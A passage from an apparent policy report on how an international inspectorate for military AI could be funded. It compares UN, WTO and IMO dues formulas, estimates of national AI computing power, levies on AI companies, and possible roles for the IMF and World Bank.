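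An endowment would go further and replace some dues with investment income. If the inspectorate could safely spend 4% of the fund each year, it would need about $3.7 billion to cover its whole $149 million budget, or about $820 million to cover only the 22% that one contributor might withhold. The Crop Trust, an international organisation that supports seed collections from an endowment, is a precedent, but its work does not involve military secrets. Governments that could raise billions at once could also pay ordinary dues for decades, and with an endowment they would lose the control that comes with approving a budget.

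The small inspectorate, at $11 million a year, is a more realistic candidate for an endowment, which would need to be about $275 million. A handful of governments could raise that without the United States or China, although both would still have to let the inspectors in.

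## How could the bill be divided among states and companies?

Suppose an inspectorate costs $200 million a year. The United States would pay $44 million if members used the UN scale, and about $144 million if they shared the cost in proportion to their AI computing power. The UN scale is probably the better basis, since governments already use it and nobody can measure computing power accurately enough to base bills on it. AI companies could easily afford the whole $200 million, but collecting it would require the cooperation of their home governments, especially the US government.

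### Four ways to divide a budget

| Rule | How to work out a payment | Who gains | How to game it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability to pay (United Nations) | National income, adjusted for debt and poverty, with a floor and a ceiling | Poor countries, and the United States because of the ceiling | Bargain over the ceiling or understate income |
| Benefit received (World Trade Organization, WTO) | A member's trade ÷ all members' trade | Large economies that trade little for their size | Dispute what counts as a benefit |
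| Scale of the activity (International Maritime Organization, IMO) | The tonnage of a member's fleet ÷ all members' tonnage | Countries whose shipowners register abroad | Register the ships elsewhere |
| Fee for a service | Price × number of services | Anyone who does not use the service | Use it less or find a laxer provider |

The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments* (2024) starts from each country's national income, averaged over three and six years, and makes an allowance for debt. Countries with below-average income per head then get a discount:

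discount = 0.8 × (1 − income per head ÷ world average)

A country at half the world average therefore gets 40% off, and richer countries make up the difference. Finally, the UN applies its floor of 0.001% and its ceilings of 0.01% for the least developed countries and 22% for everyone else. According to the Better World Campaign (2025), which promotes American support for the UN, the United States is the only developed country whose dues are capped this way.

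Governments supply their own income figures, but understating them would be awkward because lenders and investors read the same statistics. Averaging income over several years matters more, because a fast-growing country pays on what it used to earn and catches up later. China's UN assessment rate, for example, rose from the 15.25% recorded in the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* to 20.004% for 2025 to 2027.

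At the WTO, each member's bill depends on its share of international trade. Ireland, whose exports are large for its size, paid 1.877% in 2023, four times its current UN rate, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023). Japan paid 3.791%, a little over half its UN rate. Third World Network reported that the proposed US bill for 2024 was 23.7 million Swiss francs, roughly 12% of the budget. Despite being charged a lower rate than at the UN, the United States was among ten members at least a year behind on payments, according to internal documents cited in the Express Tribune's *WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears*.

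A country's trade is a fair measure of what it gains from trade rules, but there is no similar measure of what it would gain from oversight of military AI. A small country next to a great power might benefit most from inspections of its neighbour, but charging it the most would make little sense. Charging for each inspection report would be simpler, but poor members would then stop asking for reports.

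The IMO's tonnage rule assigns large shares of its budget to some countries that pay little to the UN. Liberia and the Marshall Islands pay the UN's minimum rate, yet they are among seven countries that have about 58% of the world's shipping capacity under their flags, according to Shipping Australia (2025). Most of the ships' owners live elsewhere and choose a flag for its fees and rules. The flag state can recover its dues from them. The sums are small, since IMO members will pay a total of £38.1 million in 2026. An AI company could likewise put its servers in a country outside the treaty and rent them to a member country's army.

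### Dividing $200 million

The example below assumes that every UN member joins. South Korea represents the middle powers and Somalia represents poor states. The military spending figures are for 2025 and come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). The computing figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

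| Country | UN scale | Military spending | AI computing power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $44.0 million | $66.1 million | About $144 million |
| China | $40.0 million | $23.3 million | About $20 million |
| South Korea | $4.7 million | $3.3 million | Part of the $36 million below |
| Somalia | $4,000 | $13,800 | Probably close to nothing |
| Everyone except the United States and China | $116.0 million | $110.6 million | About $36 million |

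A reliable figure for South Korea's computing capacity is hard to find. If the country had a tenth of the capacity outside the two great powers, which is only a guess, it would pay $3.6 million.

The UN scale is the most expensive rule for China and the least expensive for the United States, so each country's negotiators can be expected to offer principled arguments for the rule that suits their country. Most other governments would pay the least under the computing rule. It would save them about $80 million in total compared with the UN scale, and the United States would cover both that amount and China's saving.

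Dividing the bill by military spending would be hard on Ukraine, which spent an estimated $84.1 billion in 2025 because Russia had invaded it. Ukraine would owe $5.8 million, 39 times as much as under the UN scale. SIPRI also counts military aid as the donor's spending, so the American share fell in 2025 partly because Washington approved no new aid money for Ukraine that year. The figures are also weakest for the countries where an inspectorate would most need them. SIPRI has to estimate China's total, has no usable figure for North Korea, and found that Russia classified about 79% of its national defence budget.

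UN peacekeeping uses a simpler adjustment, charging the permanent members of the Security Council more than their regular rates. United Nations tables put China's peacekeeping rate at 23.77% for 2026. At peacekeeping rates, the United States would pay about $52 million of the $200 million and China about $48 million. A treaty could apply a similar surcharge to the leading military AI powers without counting any country's chips.

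### How good are the computing figures?

China's bill under the computing rule could be anywhere from about $10 million to $36 million, depending on how one counts.

| What is counted | China's share | China's bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power that Chinese companies own, without smuggled chips | Just over 5% | About $10 million |
| Computing power that has ended up in China since 2022 | About 10% | About $20 million |
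| Large AI systems that appear in public sources, 2025 | 15% | $30 million |
| Number of chips, whatever their power | 18% | $36 million |

The ownership figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The 18% comes from Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that cites Epoch's data. It is higher because Chinese chips are, on average, less powerful. The 15% comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025). They think their data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity, but consider the distribution broadly representative.

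Smuggling explains some of the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought China computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, was about 3% of the world total. Smuggled chips would therefore add roughly $3 million to $15 million to China's bill. Renting is even harder to track, since a Chinese company can use chips in another country over the internet. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two separate estimates of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but still says the answer can't be known to within a narrow range.

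Some of these counts would miss secret military systems. Pilz and colleagues relied on company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public material, so they would have missed any data centre that an army kept secret. Epoch's 10% estimate uses customs and production records. That method can include a chip that ends up in a secret military facility, though it would not identify the chip as military. It can miss chips that a country makes in secret or smuggles in.

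Customs records can also expose smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is visible only because China published its import figures, and a government whose dues depended on such records might publish less.

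As with a charge per data centre, though, states would have little financial reason to cheat, since one percentage point of the bill is only $2 million. A state that hid chips would do so to hide its military strength, whichever formula was used.

A more basic problem is that the computing rule mostly measures civilian AI. Companies ran about 80% of the capacity that Pilz and colleagues found. The United States would pay $144 million largely because its companies sell chatbots and cloud services to the world, while a country with thousands of autonomous drones and few data centres would pay very little. The figures would also go out of date quickly. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, it would grow about 36-fold over the three years for which the UN fixes its scale.

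### Curl's advice on dues

Curl would still prefer a formula that fits the organisation's work, because members pay more willingly when their dues reflect what they get. For example, a shared research laboratory could charge each country by its number of researchers. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, Italians make up 16.1% of the personnel and Germans 9.3%, so under this formula Italy would pay more than Germany despite its smaller economy. Curl adds that members might then manipulate hiring, and recommends capping dues and hiring on merit.

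This works less well for inspections. Shipping countries want common rules for ships, and countries with many physicists want a laboratory, but a country with a lot of military AI may well not want inspectors. Charging it more because it has more to inspect makes joining even less attractive. The possessor-pays rule for chemical weapons had the same weakness.

Curl's case for flexibility is stronger. During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece had to choose between paying its CERN fees and funding its own research institutes. CERN temporarily suspended the fees and kept Greece as a member. Somalia is unlikely to need such help with a $4,000 bill, but a middle-income country in a financial crisis might. Curl also proposes penalties for members that neither pay nor agree on a payment plan, such as cutting off their access to model evaluations, computing resources or emergency help.

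Curl also wants an AI organisation to be able to do its core work even if every voluntary contribution disappeared. Voluntary money provides more than 75% of the World Health Organization's budget and 95% of the International Organization for Migration's. Some observers suspected that the World Health Organization was slow to declare COVID-19 an emergency because it feared losing Chinese donations, though this has not been established. An AI inspectorate that relied on donations would face this danger because almost any finding about the United States or China would please one of them and annoy the other. Compulsory dues reduce the problem but do not remove it, as the arrears of 2026 showed.

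Curl borrows rules for any remaining donations from the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas. An organisation would require a minimum number of donors for each project, limit how much of a programme any one donor can finance, and decide in advance which donor restrictions it will accept. With a 25% limit, for example, a fund for inspection tools would need at least four donors.

### Could audit fees pay for verification?

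Curl's last suggestion is that the organisation earn some of its own money. The International Organization for Standardization got nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on the standards it publishes, and the ITU recovered 20.9% of its 2024 budget through publication sales, radio filing fees and similar charges. An AI organisation could charge for audits. If governments required the roughly 45 companies able to build their own foundation models to undergo one each year, at about $200,000, the fees would come to:

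45 × $200,000 = $9 million

Curl rounds this up to $10 million. The unrounded figure is 4.5% of a $200 million budget and 6% of the high estimate above for an inspectorate. It would cover about four-fifths of the low estimate of $11 million. But if an audit costs $200,000 to carry out, the audits would use all of this money and leave nothing for inspecting militaries.

Raising $200 million would require a much higher fee, about $4.4 million a year from each company. That is twice the $2.2 million that Curl says listed American companies spend on average to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on financial reporting. A company that can train a leading model can afford that. But because an audit costs only $200,000, the fee would be a tax, and governments would need to justify it as a tax.

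Armed forces would have to be charged separately, since auditing a company does not give inspectors access to military data centres. A defence ministry could pay a fee for each inspection, but the money would still be public, much like a state's membership dues. The fee would also give the ministry a financial incentive to agree to fewer inspections.

### Levies on companies, chips and computing power

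Under a levy, companies would pay without the pretence that they are buying something. Proposals to tax AI companies usually have purposes other than funding oversight. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in May 2025 that perhaps 3% of the revenue from AI models could go to governments for redistribution, because of the jobs that AI might eliminate. An inspectorate would need far less money than such a tax would raise.

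| Who or what pays | Size of the base | Rate that raises $200 million a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies that build foundation models | About 45 | $4.4 million each |
| AI-related goods imported into the United States | $654 billion in 2025 | 0.03% of their value |
| AI computing power worldwide | About 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | About $9 per H100-equivalent |

The figure of 22 million H100-equivalents comes from Epoch's estimate that 660,000 were about 3% of the world total. If capacity has kept growing at Emberson's rate, about $3 per H100-equivalent would now be enough, which is too little to make anyone cancel a data centre.

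Customs officers could collect a chip levy at the border, or governments could collect it from the few firms that design the chips. A levy on computing power would fall mainly on relatively few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so they would pay about $142 million of the $200 million, or $28 million each on average. Both levies would need national laws and probably national tax collectors. A government that collected the money could then keep it, just as it can now withhold its dues.

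The United States could also exempt its own industry. President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips but exempted those meant for American data centres. A study by the economist Michael Waugh found that 97.3% of American imports of computing equipment in 2025 were shielded from tariffs, according to UA.News' *US goods imports hit record $365.3 billion in October*, which summarises a Fortune article. With exemptions like that, the 0.03% levy would raise almost nothing from computers. Washington granted them to speed up the construction of data centres at home, so it would be unlikely to support a chip tax to fund an international body.

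Companies could instead pay an international fund directly. The closest parallel is a proposed charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions, which 47 countries were backing in January 2025. The industry's main association expected the first payments in 2028 if the International Maritime Organization (IMO) approved the charge that April, but IMO members were still arguing about it in 2026. University College London counted 38 countries that supported a central fund or something similar and 17 that wanted a system without one, according to ENGINE, a news service on marine fuel. The seven flag states with most of the world's tonnage supported the original proposal. An AI levy would lack comparable support, because the United States has most of the computing power and opposes international control of AI.

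The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor, shows why an inspectorate should not count on industry money arriving soon. Its members agreed to pay dues only until the authority had enough income from other sources. More than 30 years after it was founded, the authority was still calculating each member's dues (International Seabed Authority, 2026).

### Would the inspectorate go easy on the companies that pay?

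The usual objection to industry funding is that a regulator comes to depend on the companies it regulates. The US Office of Thrift Supervision, for example, depended on fees from the savings banks it supervised, and American banks could, within limits, choose their regulator by changing their type of charter. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the office in 2007. Washington Mutual, which provided more than a tenth of the office's income, collapsed in 2008, and Congress voted in 2010 to abolish the office. Fees were only one cause of its weak supervision, but a regulator that can lose a tenth of its income if one bank leaves has a strong reason to be lenient.

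Other regulators show that fees can work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from reactor operators and other licence-holders. Congress decides how much the commission may spend, and the commission then bills them. The agency earns nothing extra if an inspector overlooks a fault, and a reactor's owner cannot switch to a more lenient nuclear regulator.

The Food and Drug Administration is a more mixed case. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the review of new medicines, and reviews have become much faster. About every five years, the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry before Congress renews the fees. Critics object that this gives companies a say in how their regulator works. Faster reviews also help patients, so the faster pace alone does not prove that the companies have captured the agency.

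An AI inspectorate could follow the nuclear commission's example. Its member states would set the budget, and companies would pay a compulsory levy that stayed the same whatever the inspectors found. One company's refusal to pay might leave a gap of 14% in the budget, nearly as large as the gap a great power can leave. But a court can make a company pay if its home government wants the law enforced, while no court can force the United States or China to pay.

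I would use a levy on companies only for company audits and shared research, and pay military inspectors from state dues. Some of the companies sell to armed forces. If they financed the inspectors, a government that disliked a report could claim that a foreign competitor's money had influenced it, and the inspectorate would have trouble proving otherwise.

### Should payment buy votes?

Each member country has one vote in the UN General Assembly and at CERN, however much it pays. The IMF and the World Bank give larger shareholders more votes. Curl recommends separating payment from votes so that developing countries have a proper say.

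Suppose the inspectorate allocated votes in proportion to dues and needed a two-thirds majority to pass its budget. Under the UN scale, the United States and China would together have 42% of the votes, enough to block a budget. If dues followed military spending, the United States would have 33.0%, just short of a veto on its own. If dues were based on computing power, it would have 72% and could pass any budget alone, so China would be very unlikely to join.

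Large contributors have a fair complaint, because 150 small states that pay almost nothing could vote for a budget that a few others must finance. One remedy is to require two majorities for the budget, one of the members and one weighted by dues. The IMO takes a milder approach, reserving ten council seats for the countries with the largest interest in providing international shipping services. MarineLink's *2026-2027 IMO Council Elected* (2025) lists Liberia and Panama in that group alongside the United States and China. An inspectorate could likewise reserve seats for the leading military AI powers, with one vote each.

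Giving the largest contributors more influence might not make them pay on time. The United States can already block WTO decisions it dislikes, because members normally decide by consensus, and it fell behind on its contributions there too. Whatever the voting rule for the budget, states should not vote on which data centre inspectors visit next, because the largest contributors would also have the most to inspect.

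## Could the IMF or the World Bank pay?

The World Bank could hold money that governments give for civilian work on military AI, such as training the officials who review arms purchases. It probably could not pay inspectors, because its rules keep it out of military spending. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is even less able to pay, since it lends to countries in payments crises. But it could do some monitoring, because it already reviews nearly every country's economy, including those of the United States and China.

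### Who has suggested it?

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for the IMF or the World Bank to finance oversight of military AI. The UN Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), which reprints submissions from governments and outside groups, was a natural place for one. The Secretary-General's summary of the states' views does not mention the IMF, the World Bank or any other payer.

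Some submissions ask for things that would cost money. The Stop Killer Robots Youth Network wants independent verification bodies to regularly audit compliance, and the InterAgency Institute asks for funding for research on military AI in the Global South. Neither names a funder. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom mentions banks only to ask them not to invest in military AI.

Two governments raised objections that would apply to a loan with inspections attached. Egypt opposed "arbitrary international oversight mechanisms", and Indonesia opposed conditions that restrict poorer countries' access to AI. Indonesia had to accept very unpopular IMF conditions during the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, which may explain its objection.

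The closest proposal is for civilian AI and takes up one row of a table in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The paper suggests setting up AI development funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks to pay for research, infrastructure and public data in developing countries, and gives the Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects, as one model. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) suggests "AI development bonds" but doesn't name the specialised entity that would issue them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which is about detecting AI systems that escape human control, favours philanthropic money and joint contributions from governments.

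In a lecture at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in October 2025, Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, proposed a scientific body to monitor AI risks from financial fraud to autonomous weapons, according to *Toward a New Multilateralism for AI* (Gundani, 2025). The body would be modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Gundani does not report any suggestion that the IMF or the World Bank should finance it.

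### How they get and spend money

Each of the IMF's 191 members pays in a quota based largely on the size of its economy. A member normally pays a quarter of it in major currencies or the IMF's reserve asset and the rest in its own currency. The quota largely determines a member's votes and how much it can borrow. The IMF lends to governments that cannot pay for imports or service their foreign debts, usually in instalments and on conditions. It also runs trusts that lend cheaply to poor countries, and donors pay for much of its technical help, such as training for tax officials.

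The World Bank has two main lending arms. The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD) lends mostly to middle-income governments. Its members have paid in a small part of its capital and promised the rest if needed, so it can borrow cheaply by selling bonds. The International Development Association (IDA) gives grants and very cheap loans to the poorest countries. Donors refill it every three years, and the round that began in July 2025 is worth $100 billion, including $23.7 billion from donors. The Bank also manages trust funds for other people's projects.

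An AI inspectorate would need income, not a loan it has to repay. Its cost should therefore be compared with the IMF's running costs, roughly $1.5 billion a year, rather than with the $1 trillion or so that the IMF can lend. The high estimate for an inspectorate, $149 million a year, would add about a tenth to those running costs. Members could afford the increase, but they would certainly notice it.

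If the IBRD instead lent developing countries $148.8 million to cover one year of inspections, at 5% interest and with the principal repaid in 20 equal yearly instalments, they would pay about $78 million in interest and $227 million in total. The United States does not borrow from the Bank, so the countries that do would be paying for inspections of American data centres.

The IMF could avoid this by paying from its own income, but much of that income comes from charges on its loans. Countries that borrow heavily also pay surcharges, and Argentina, Ukraine and Egypt have been among the largest payers. Ukraine would therefore help pay for inspections of much richer states.

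Still, the IMF and the IBRD have a big advantage over the UN in that they don't depend on yearly dues. Both cover their salaries mainly from lending and investments, so a government that dislikes their work cannot leave them short of cash within months, as late payers did to the chemical weapons inspectors in 2026. IDA is more exposed, because a donor can cut its pledge in the next round.

Another attraction of the IMF is its membership, which is larger than the IAEA's and includes the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and Iran, though not North Korea. The World Bank also has offices in most developing countries, with staff who know how to run public projects there. But neither institution employs people who could tell whether someone has tampered with a rack of AI chips.

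### What their founding treaties allow

Each institution has a founding treaty called its Articles of Agreement. The IMF's Articles let it lend its general resources to members with balance-of-payments problems, meaning they lack the foreign currency to meet their obligations. An inspectorate could not borrow this way because it is not a member and has no balance of payments. Article V also lets the IMF administer money that members contribute for other services, but these must fit the IMF's purposes, which are mostly monetary.

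The IMF has interpreted its purposes more broadly over time. In 2022, for example, it created a trust that makes long-term loans to help countries deal with climate change and prepare for pandemics. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Applying the IMF's Mandate* examines how the IMF made such decisions between 2012 and 2023. In April 2025 the Treasury secretary of the US, the IMF's largest shareholder, Scott Bessent, accused it of "mission creep" over its work on climate, gender and social issues. Paying for oversight of military AI would be further from the IMF's purposes than any of this work.

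The World Bank's written limits are stricter. Article IV of the IBRD's Articles forbids the Bank to interfere in a member's political affairs and requires it to base its decisions only on economic considerations. IDA has the same rule. The Bank's lawyers have interpreted "economic" broadly enough to let it work on corruption and the courts, since both affect growth.

The ban on political considerations applies whatever the goal, including peace. Supporters of a wider role can cite the history of the two institutions, which governments created during the Second World War to bring prosperity in the hope of fostering peace, as commentators at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, point out. The IBRD's Articles list the return of factories to peacetime production among its purposes, but both institutions pursue peace through economic work.

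The Bank's restriction on military spending is a separate obstacle. When the Bank lends to support a government's budget, its standard terms exclude goods for military or paramilitary purposes. The restriction does not cover the borrower's own money, so a government that gets a loan for schools may find it easier to buy drones.

Some of these limits are policies, which are easier to change than the Articles. In June 2025 the Bank dropped its long-standing refusal to finance nuclear power and agreed to work with the IAEA, partly to improve its ability to advise on safeguards. The IAEA remains responsible for inspections. The Bank could play a similar supporting role if an AI inspectorate existed, but this precedent gives little reason to think it would finance one.

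### Mines, soldiers and Gaza

The Bank has worked close to armed forces before. In 1996, after the war in Bosnia, it helped to finance mine clearance there. Guidelines from 1997 required clearance to be part of a development project or prepare the way for one, to make economic sense and to be under civilian authority. Under those rules, the Bank could pay to remove mines so that farmers can return to their fields, but not so that an army can advance.

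The Bank went further on demobilisation. From 2002 to 2009 it managed a programme for former fighters in seven countries in and around Africa's Great Lakes region. IDA and a group of donors provided nearly half a billion dollars, and the programme helped close to 300,000 people return to civilian life. The Bank could pay to train a former soldier as a carpenter, but its policy on conflict ruled out direct support for disarming combatants, so governments and the UN had to collect the weapons.

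Counting chips in a military data centre is closer to disarmament work, such as collecting rifles. The Bank could probably finance training for civilian procurement officers or export-control staff if the borrower made an economic case, since that looks more like teaching carpentry to former fighters.

The World Bank can interpret its rules loosely when its main shareholders agree, as it did for Gaza in 1993. After Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization signed the first Oslo accord that year, the Bank put $50 million of its surplus into a trust fund for Gaza. Gaza was not a member, and the Articles reserve the Bank's resources for the benefit of members, but the Bank argued that members would benefit from the grant. The same sum would pay for more than four years of the low-cost AI inspectorate, at $11 million a year. However, the money for Gaza went to civilian reconstruction,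 and the United States strongly supported the peace process.

The two institutions could contribute in four ways:

| Role | IMF | World Bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paying from its own resources | Very unlikely, because oversight has no balance-of-payments purpose | Possible for civilian training, unlikely for inspection |
| Acting as trustee | Possible only for services that fit its monetary purposes | Plausible, especially for civilian work |
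| Attaching conditions to loans | Would miss the leading military AI powers | Much the same, except that China still borrows a little |
| Monitoring | Could track spending and trade in most countries | Could review security budgets when governments agree |

### Acting as trustee

A trustee holds, invests and pays out donors' money, and keeps the accounts. The World Bank does this for the Global Environment Facility and the Pandemic Fund, among others, and in many of these funds a separate board chooses the projects. The Bank also manages the money behind a vaccine bond scheme. It could invest the endowment of about $275 million that a small AI inspectorate would need, and Bank staff would not have to judge whether a state had cheated.

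Some of the military limits still apply when the Bank acts as a trustee. After the Taliban fell in 2001, donors paid for much of the Afghan government through a trust fund that the Bank administered. That fund could pay teachers and other civil servants, but donors used a separate one at the UN Development Programme for police salaries, because paying the police fell outside the Bank's mandate. Donors to military AI oversight could divide the work the same way, with the Bank handling civilian training and a UN body paying the inspectors. Two funds would cost more to run than one, but a legal dispute over the inspectors would not hold up the training.

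The Bank has some experience of paying for compliance. In 1999 it began managing a $150 million programme, financed under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, to help China stop making chlorofluorocarbons. China received the money in yearly instalments, and auditors checked production at the factories. The programme resembles an inspection regime more than mine clearance does, and it shows that the Bank can link payments to verified results. It worked partly because factory output could be measured and the chemicals were not military secrets.

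Even a trustee with no say over projects can be drawn into a political dispute. The Bretton Woods Project's *Banga’s decision to join US-led Board of Peace raises questions* (2026) criticises the World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, for joining the board that the United States set up for Gaza. The project, a campaign group that scrutinises the Bank and the IMF, reports that most of the Bank's European members declined to join the board and that civil-society groups condemned the Bank's role as trustee of a new Gaza reconstruction fund. A trust fund for military AI with mostly American or mostly Chinese money would attract similar suspicion, even if the Bank kept careful accounts.

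### Attaching conditions to loans

The IMF could in theory withhold a loan until the borrower declared its military AI systems or let inspectors in. Robert McNamara, a former US defence secretary and World Bank president, proposed a similar condition in 1991, when he suggested tying financial aid to cuts in military spending. The IMF's Executive Board agreed that year that military spending could affect an economy, but it left each government to judge how much spending its country's security required.

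Under its current guidelines, the IMF should set only conditions that are critical to the goals of a loan programme or to monitoring it. A target for the budget deficit qualifies, and it can put pressure on defence spending as well as other spending. A rule about human control of drones would be hard to justify on these grounds.

A deficit target does little to restrict spending on weapons, as Pakistan's case shows. In May 2025, during fighting between India and Pakistan, the IMF approved an instalment of about $1 billion for Pakistan. India abstained and warned that the money could be misused. A month later Pakistan announced a 20% increase in its defence budget while cutting total government spending, and the IMF programme continued. The IMF was mainly concerned with the overall budget balance.

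The bigger problem is that the United States, China and Russia do not depend on either lender. None of them has an IMF loan. The World Bank has approved no new lending to Russia since 2014, and China could easily do without the modest amounts it still borrows from the IBRD. Strict loan conditions would therefore affect countries such as Pakistan, Egypt and Ukraine. Inspectors might examine Ukraine's targeting software but not Russia's, which would be unfair and could help Russia if the findings leaked.

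A narrower condition makes more sense. If the World Bank financed a public data centre, it could require the borrower to keep the site civilian and accept occasional checks. This would follow from the Bank's ban on military goods, but it would cover very little of the world's computing power, since the largest owners do not need the Bank's loans.

### Monitoring

The IMF is the strongest candidate because its reviews include countries that never borrow from it. Its economists visit most members every year under Article IV of its Articles of Agreement to collect data and discuss policy with officials. The United States and China both take part.

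The IMF and the World Bank have added a security topic to this work before. After the attacks of September 2001, they began to assess how well countries prevented money laundering and the financing of terrorism, using standards written by a separate international task force. They made the assessments permanent in 2004, and donors later paid for technical help through a trust fund at the IMF. For military AI, another body could write the standards while the IMF collected the economic data. But money laundering passes through banks, which the IMF already understood, and the United States strongly supported the earlier effort.

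The IMF could use its present methods to look at imports of computing equipment, investment in data centres and total defence budgets. Its economists could raise discrepancies with the governments concerned, such as the gap described earlier between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade. The economists would also need the UN's product-by-product trade data, because the IMF's own figures on trade between countries give only totals.

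The IMF has a right to far less information than inspectors would need. Under Article VIII, members need not provide information that would disclose the affairs of individual companies, and companies own most of the large data centres. Governments can also report defence spending as a single figure. The IMF might notice that a country was spending heavily on computing but not learn whether it was using the computers to choose targets.

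World Bank staff have looked more closely at security budgets in a few countries. In 2017, for example, the Bank and the UN published a review of Somalia's spending on security and justice. Such a review could show what an army paid for AI software and whether it had followed procurement rules. But these reviews depend on the government's cooperation, and the governments most willing to share their accounts tend to be those that rely on donors.

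Neither institution's current AI work deals with oversight of military AI. The IMF has an AI Preparedness Index, which compares how ready countries are to use the technology, and Gundani describes IMF papers and seminars on productivity and on the gap between rich and poor countries. Some of the World Bank's AI work is internal. ESM (2026), a blog post from the euro area's rescue fund, describes four AI tools that Bank teams built in six to nine months, one of which catches errors that could lead to overdraft costs. This work gives both institutions some familiarity with AI, but it is very different from checking how armed forces use it.

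### Who would control the money?

The United States has about 16.5% of the votes at the IMF. The most important decisions, such as changing quotas or amending most of the Articles of Agreement, need 85%, so the United States can block them alone. It can also block amendments to the Articles of the World Bank's IBRD, which need 85% too.

The United States could use this veto to stop the members from adding military oversight to either treaty, but it cannot formally block an ordinary loan on its own, because a loan needs only a simple majority. In practice, the boards usually seek consensus, and few governments would want to start a military AI programme against the wishes of the United States, the largest shareholder.

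Weighted votes may also affect where the money goes. In *The Global Democratic Deficit*, a World Inequality Lab working paper, Druschke and Nievas (2026) collected data on contributions, votes and spending at more than 60 international organisations from 1920 to 2024. They measured each developing country's alignment with the G7, seven large Western-aligned economies, by counting its cooperation agreements with the group over five-year periods. They classed the top quarter of countries in each year as aligned and calculated the share of each institution's money that went to them.

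| Institution | Share of funds going to aligned countries | Their share of developing countries' population | Their share of developing countries' GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBRD | About 70% | 52% | 48% |
| IMF | 67% | 6% | 3% |

The headline figure of about 70% combines two very different results. Aligned countries got about a third more than their share of population from the IBRD and eleven times that share from the IMF. But population is a poor measure for the IMF, because it lends only to countries in financial trouble and a few very large loans can dominate its total.

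At the UN, about 20% of funds went to aligned countries, close to their share of population and GDP. Druschke and Nievas see this as evidence that institutions favour the partners of powerful states when voting power depends on financial contributions. The comparison is inexact because, for the UN, they measured alignment with the Security Council's permanent members, which include China and Russia.

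They also checked whether the pattern held with other measures of alignment, such as defence alliances and trade agreements, and whether lending changed when elections brought in new governments. The association remained strong, but they caution against treating it as strictly causal. Countries may sign agreements with the G7 because they hope for loans, and a government with a capable civil service may be better at negotiating both agreements and loans.

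Druschke and Nievas's most vivid example is Argentina. In September 2025, after President Javier Milei's party lost a local election and markets fell, Bessent and President Trump publicly backed Argentina. On the same day as Trump's statement, the World Bank announced that it would speed up its support, and the head of the IMF signalled agreement with Washington soon afterwards. Druschke and Nievas call this sequence anecdotal, and Argentina's financial problems were serious enough to justify help without American pressure.

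The study is about loans and grants, so it cannot show that either institution would bias an inspection. But it gives governments outside the Western camp a reason to object to the same shareholders controlling the inspectors' budget. High-income countries have about 70% of the IMF's votes, and the G7 alone has about 41%. Relative to the size of its economy, a country in the poorest fifth pays about 26 times as much per percentage point of votes as one in the richest fifth.

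Governance reform looks unlikely soon. IEP@BU argues that American policy on the dollar could make it nearly impossible at the IMF, and sees a benefit for Europe in past delays to the redistribution of votes. The Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 Wrap-up* (2026) is more critical and blames flawed governance for both institutions' weak response to the economic effects of the war on Iran.

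Donors could avoid these voting rules by using the Bank only as a trustee. The Bank is the trustee of the Global Environment Facility, but the Facility has its own council, which normally decides by consensus. If the council has to vote, a proposal needs the support of 60% of the participating countries and of donors that provided 60% of the contributions. A fund for civilian training on military AI could copy this rule, so that neither the donors nor the recipients could decide alone how to spend the money.

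## Who would pay for capacity-building?

A few interested governments pay for much of the help that states now get with military AI, and they will probably have to keep doing so. The UN has proposed a Global Fund for AI worth $1 billion to $3 billion, but it is meant for civilian development, and nobody seems to have pledged money to it by December 2026. Help with military AI could cost far less, perhaps $10 million a year. But aid agencies, which have the most experience of this kind of work, can rarely spend their money on armed forces.

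### The plan for a Global Fund for AI

In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General for options for voluntary financing of AI capacity-building. The United Nations responded in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966), which sorts countries into five tiers of "AI maturity" based on factors such as computing power, data and skilled workers.

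| Tier | Typical situation | Likely sources of money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable electricity and internet, few experts, usually no national AI strategy | Domestic revenue, aid, philanthropy |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic computing at a university or ministry, first pilots in health or farming | Much the same |
| 2, "AI ready" | A national data centre or computing cluster, some start-ups | Grants mixed with development loans and patient investors |
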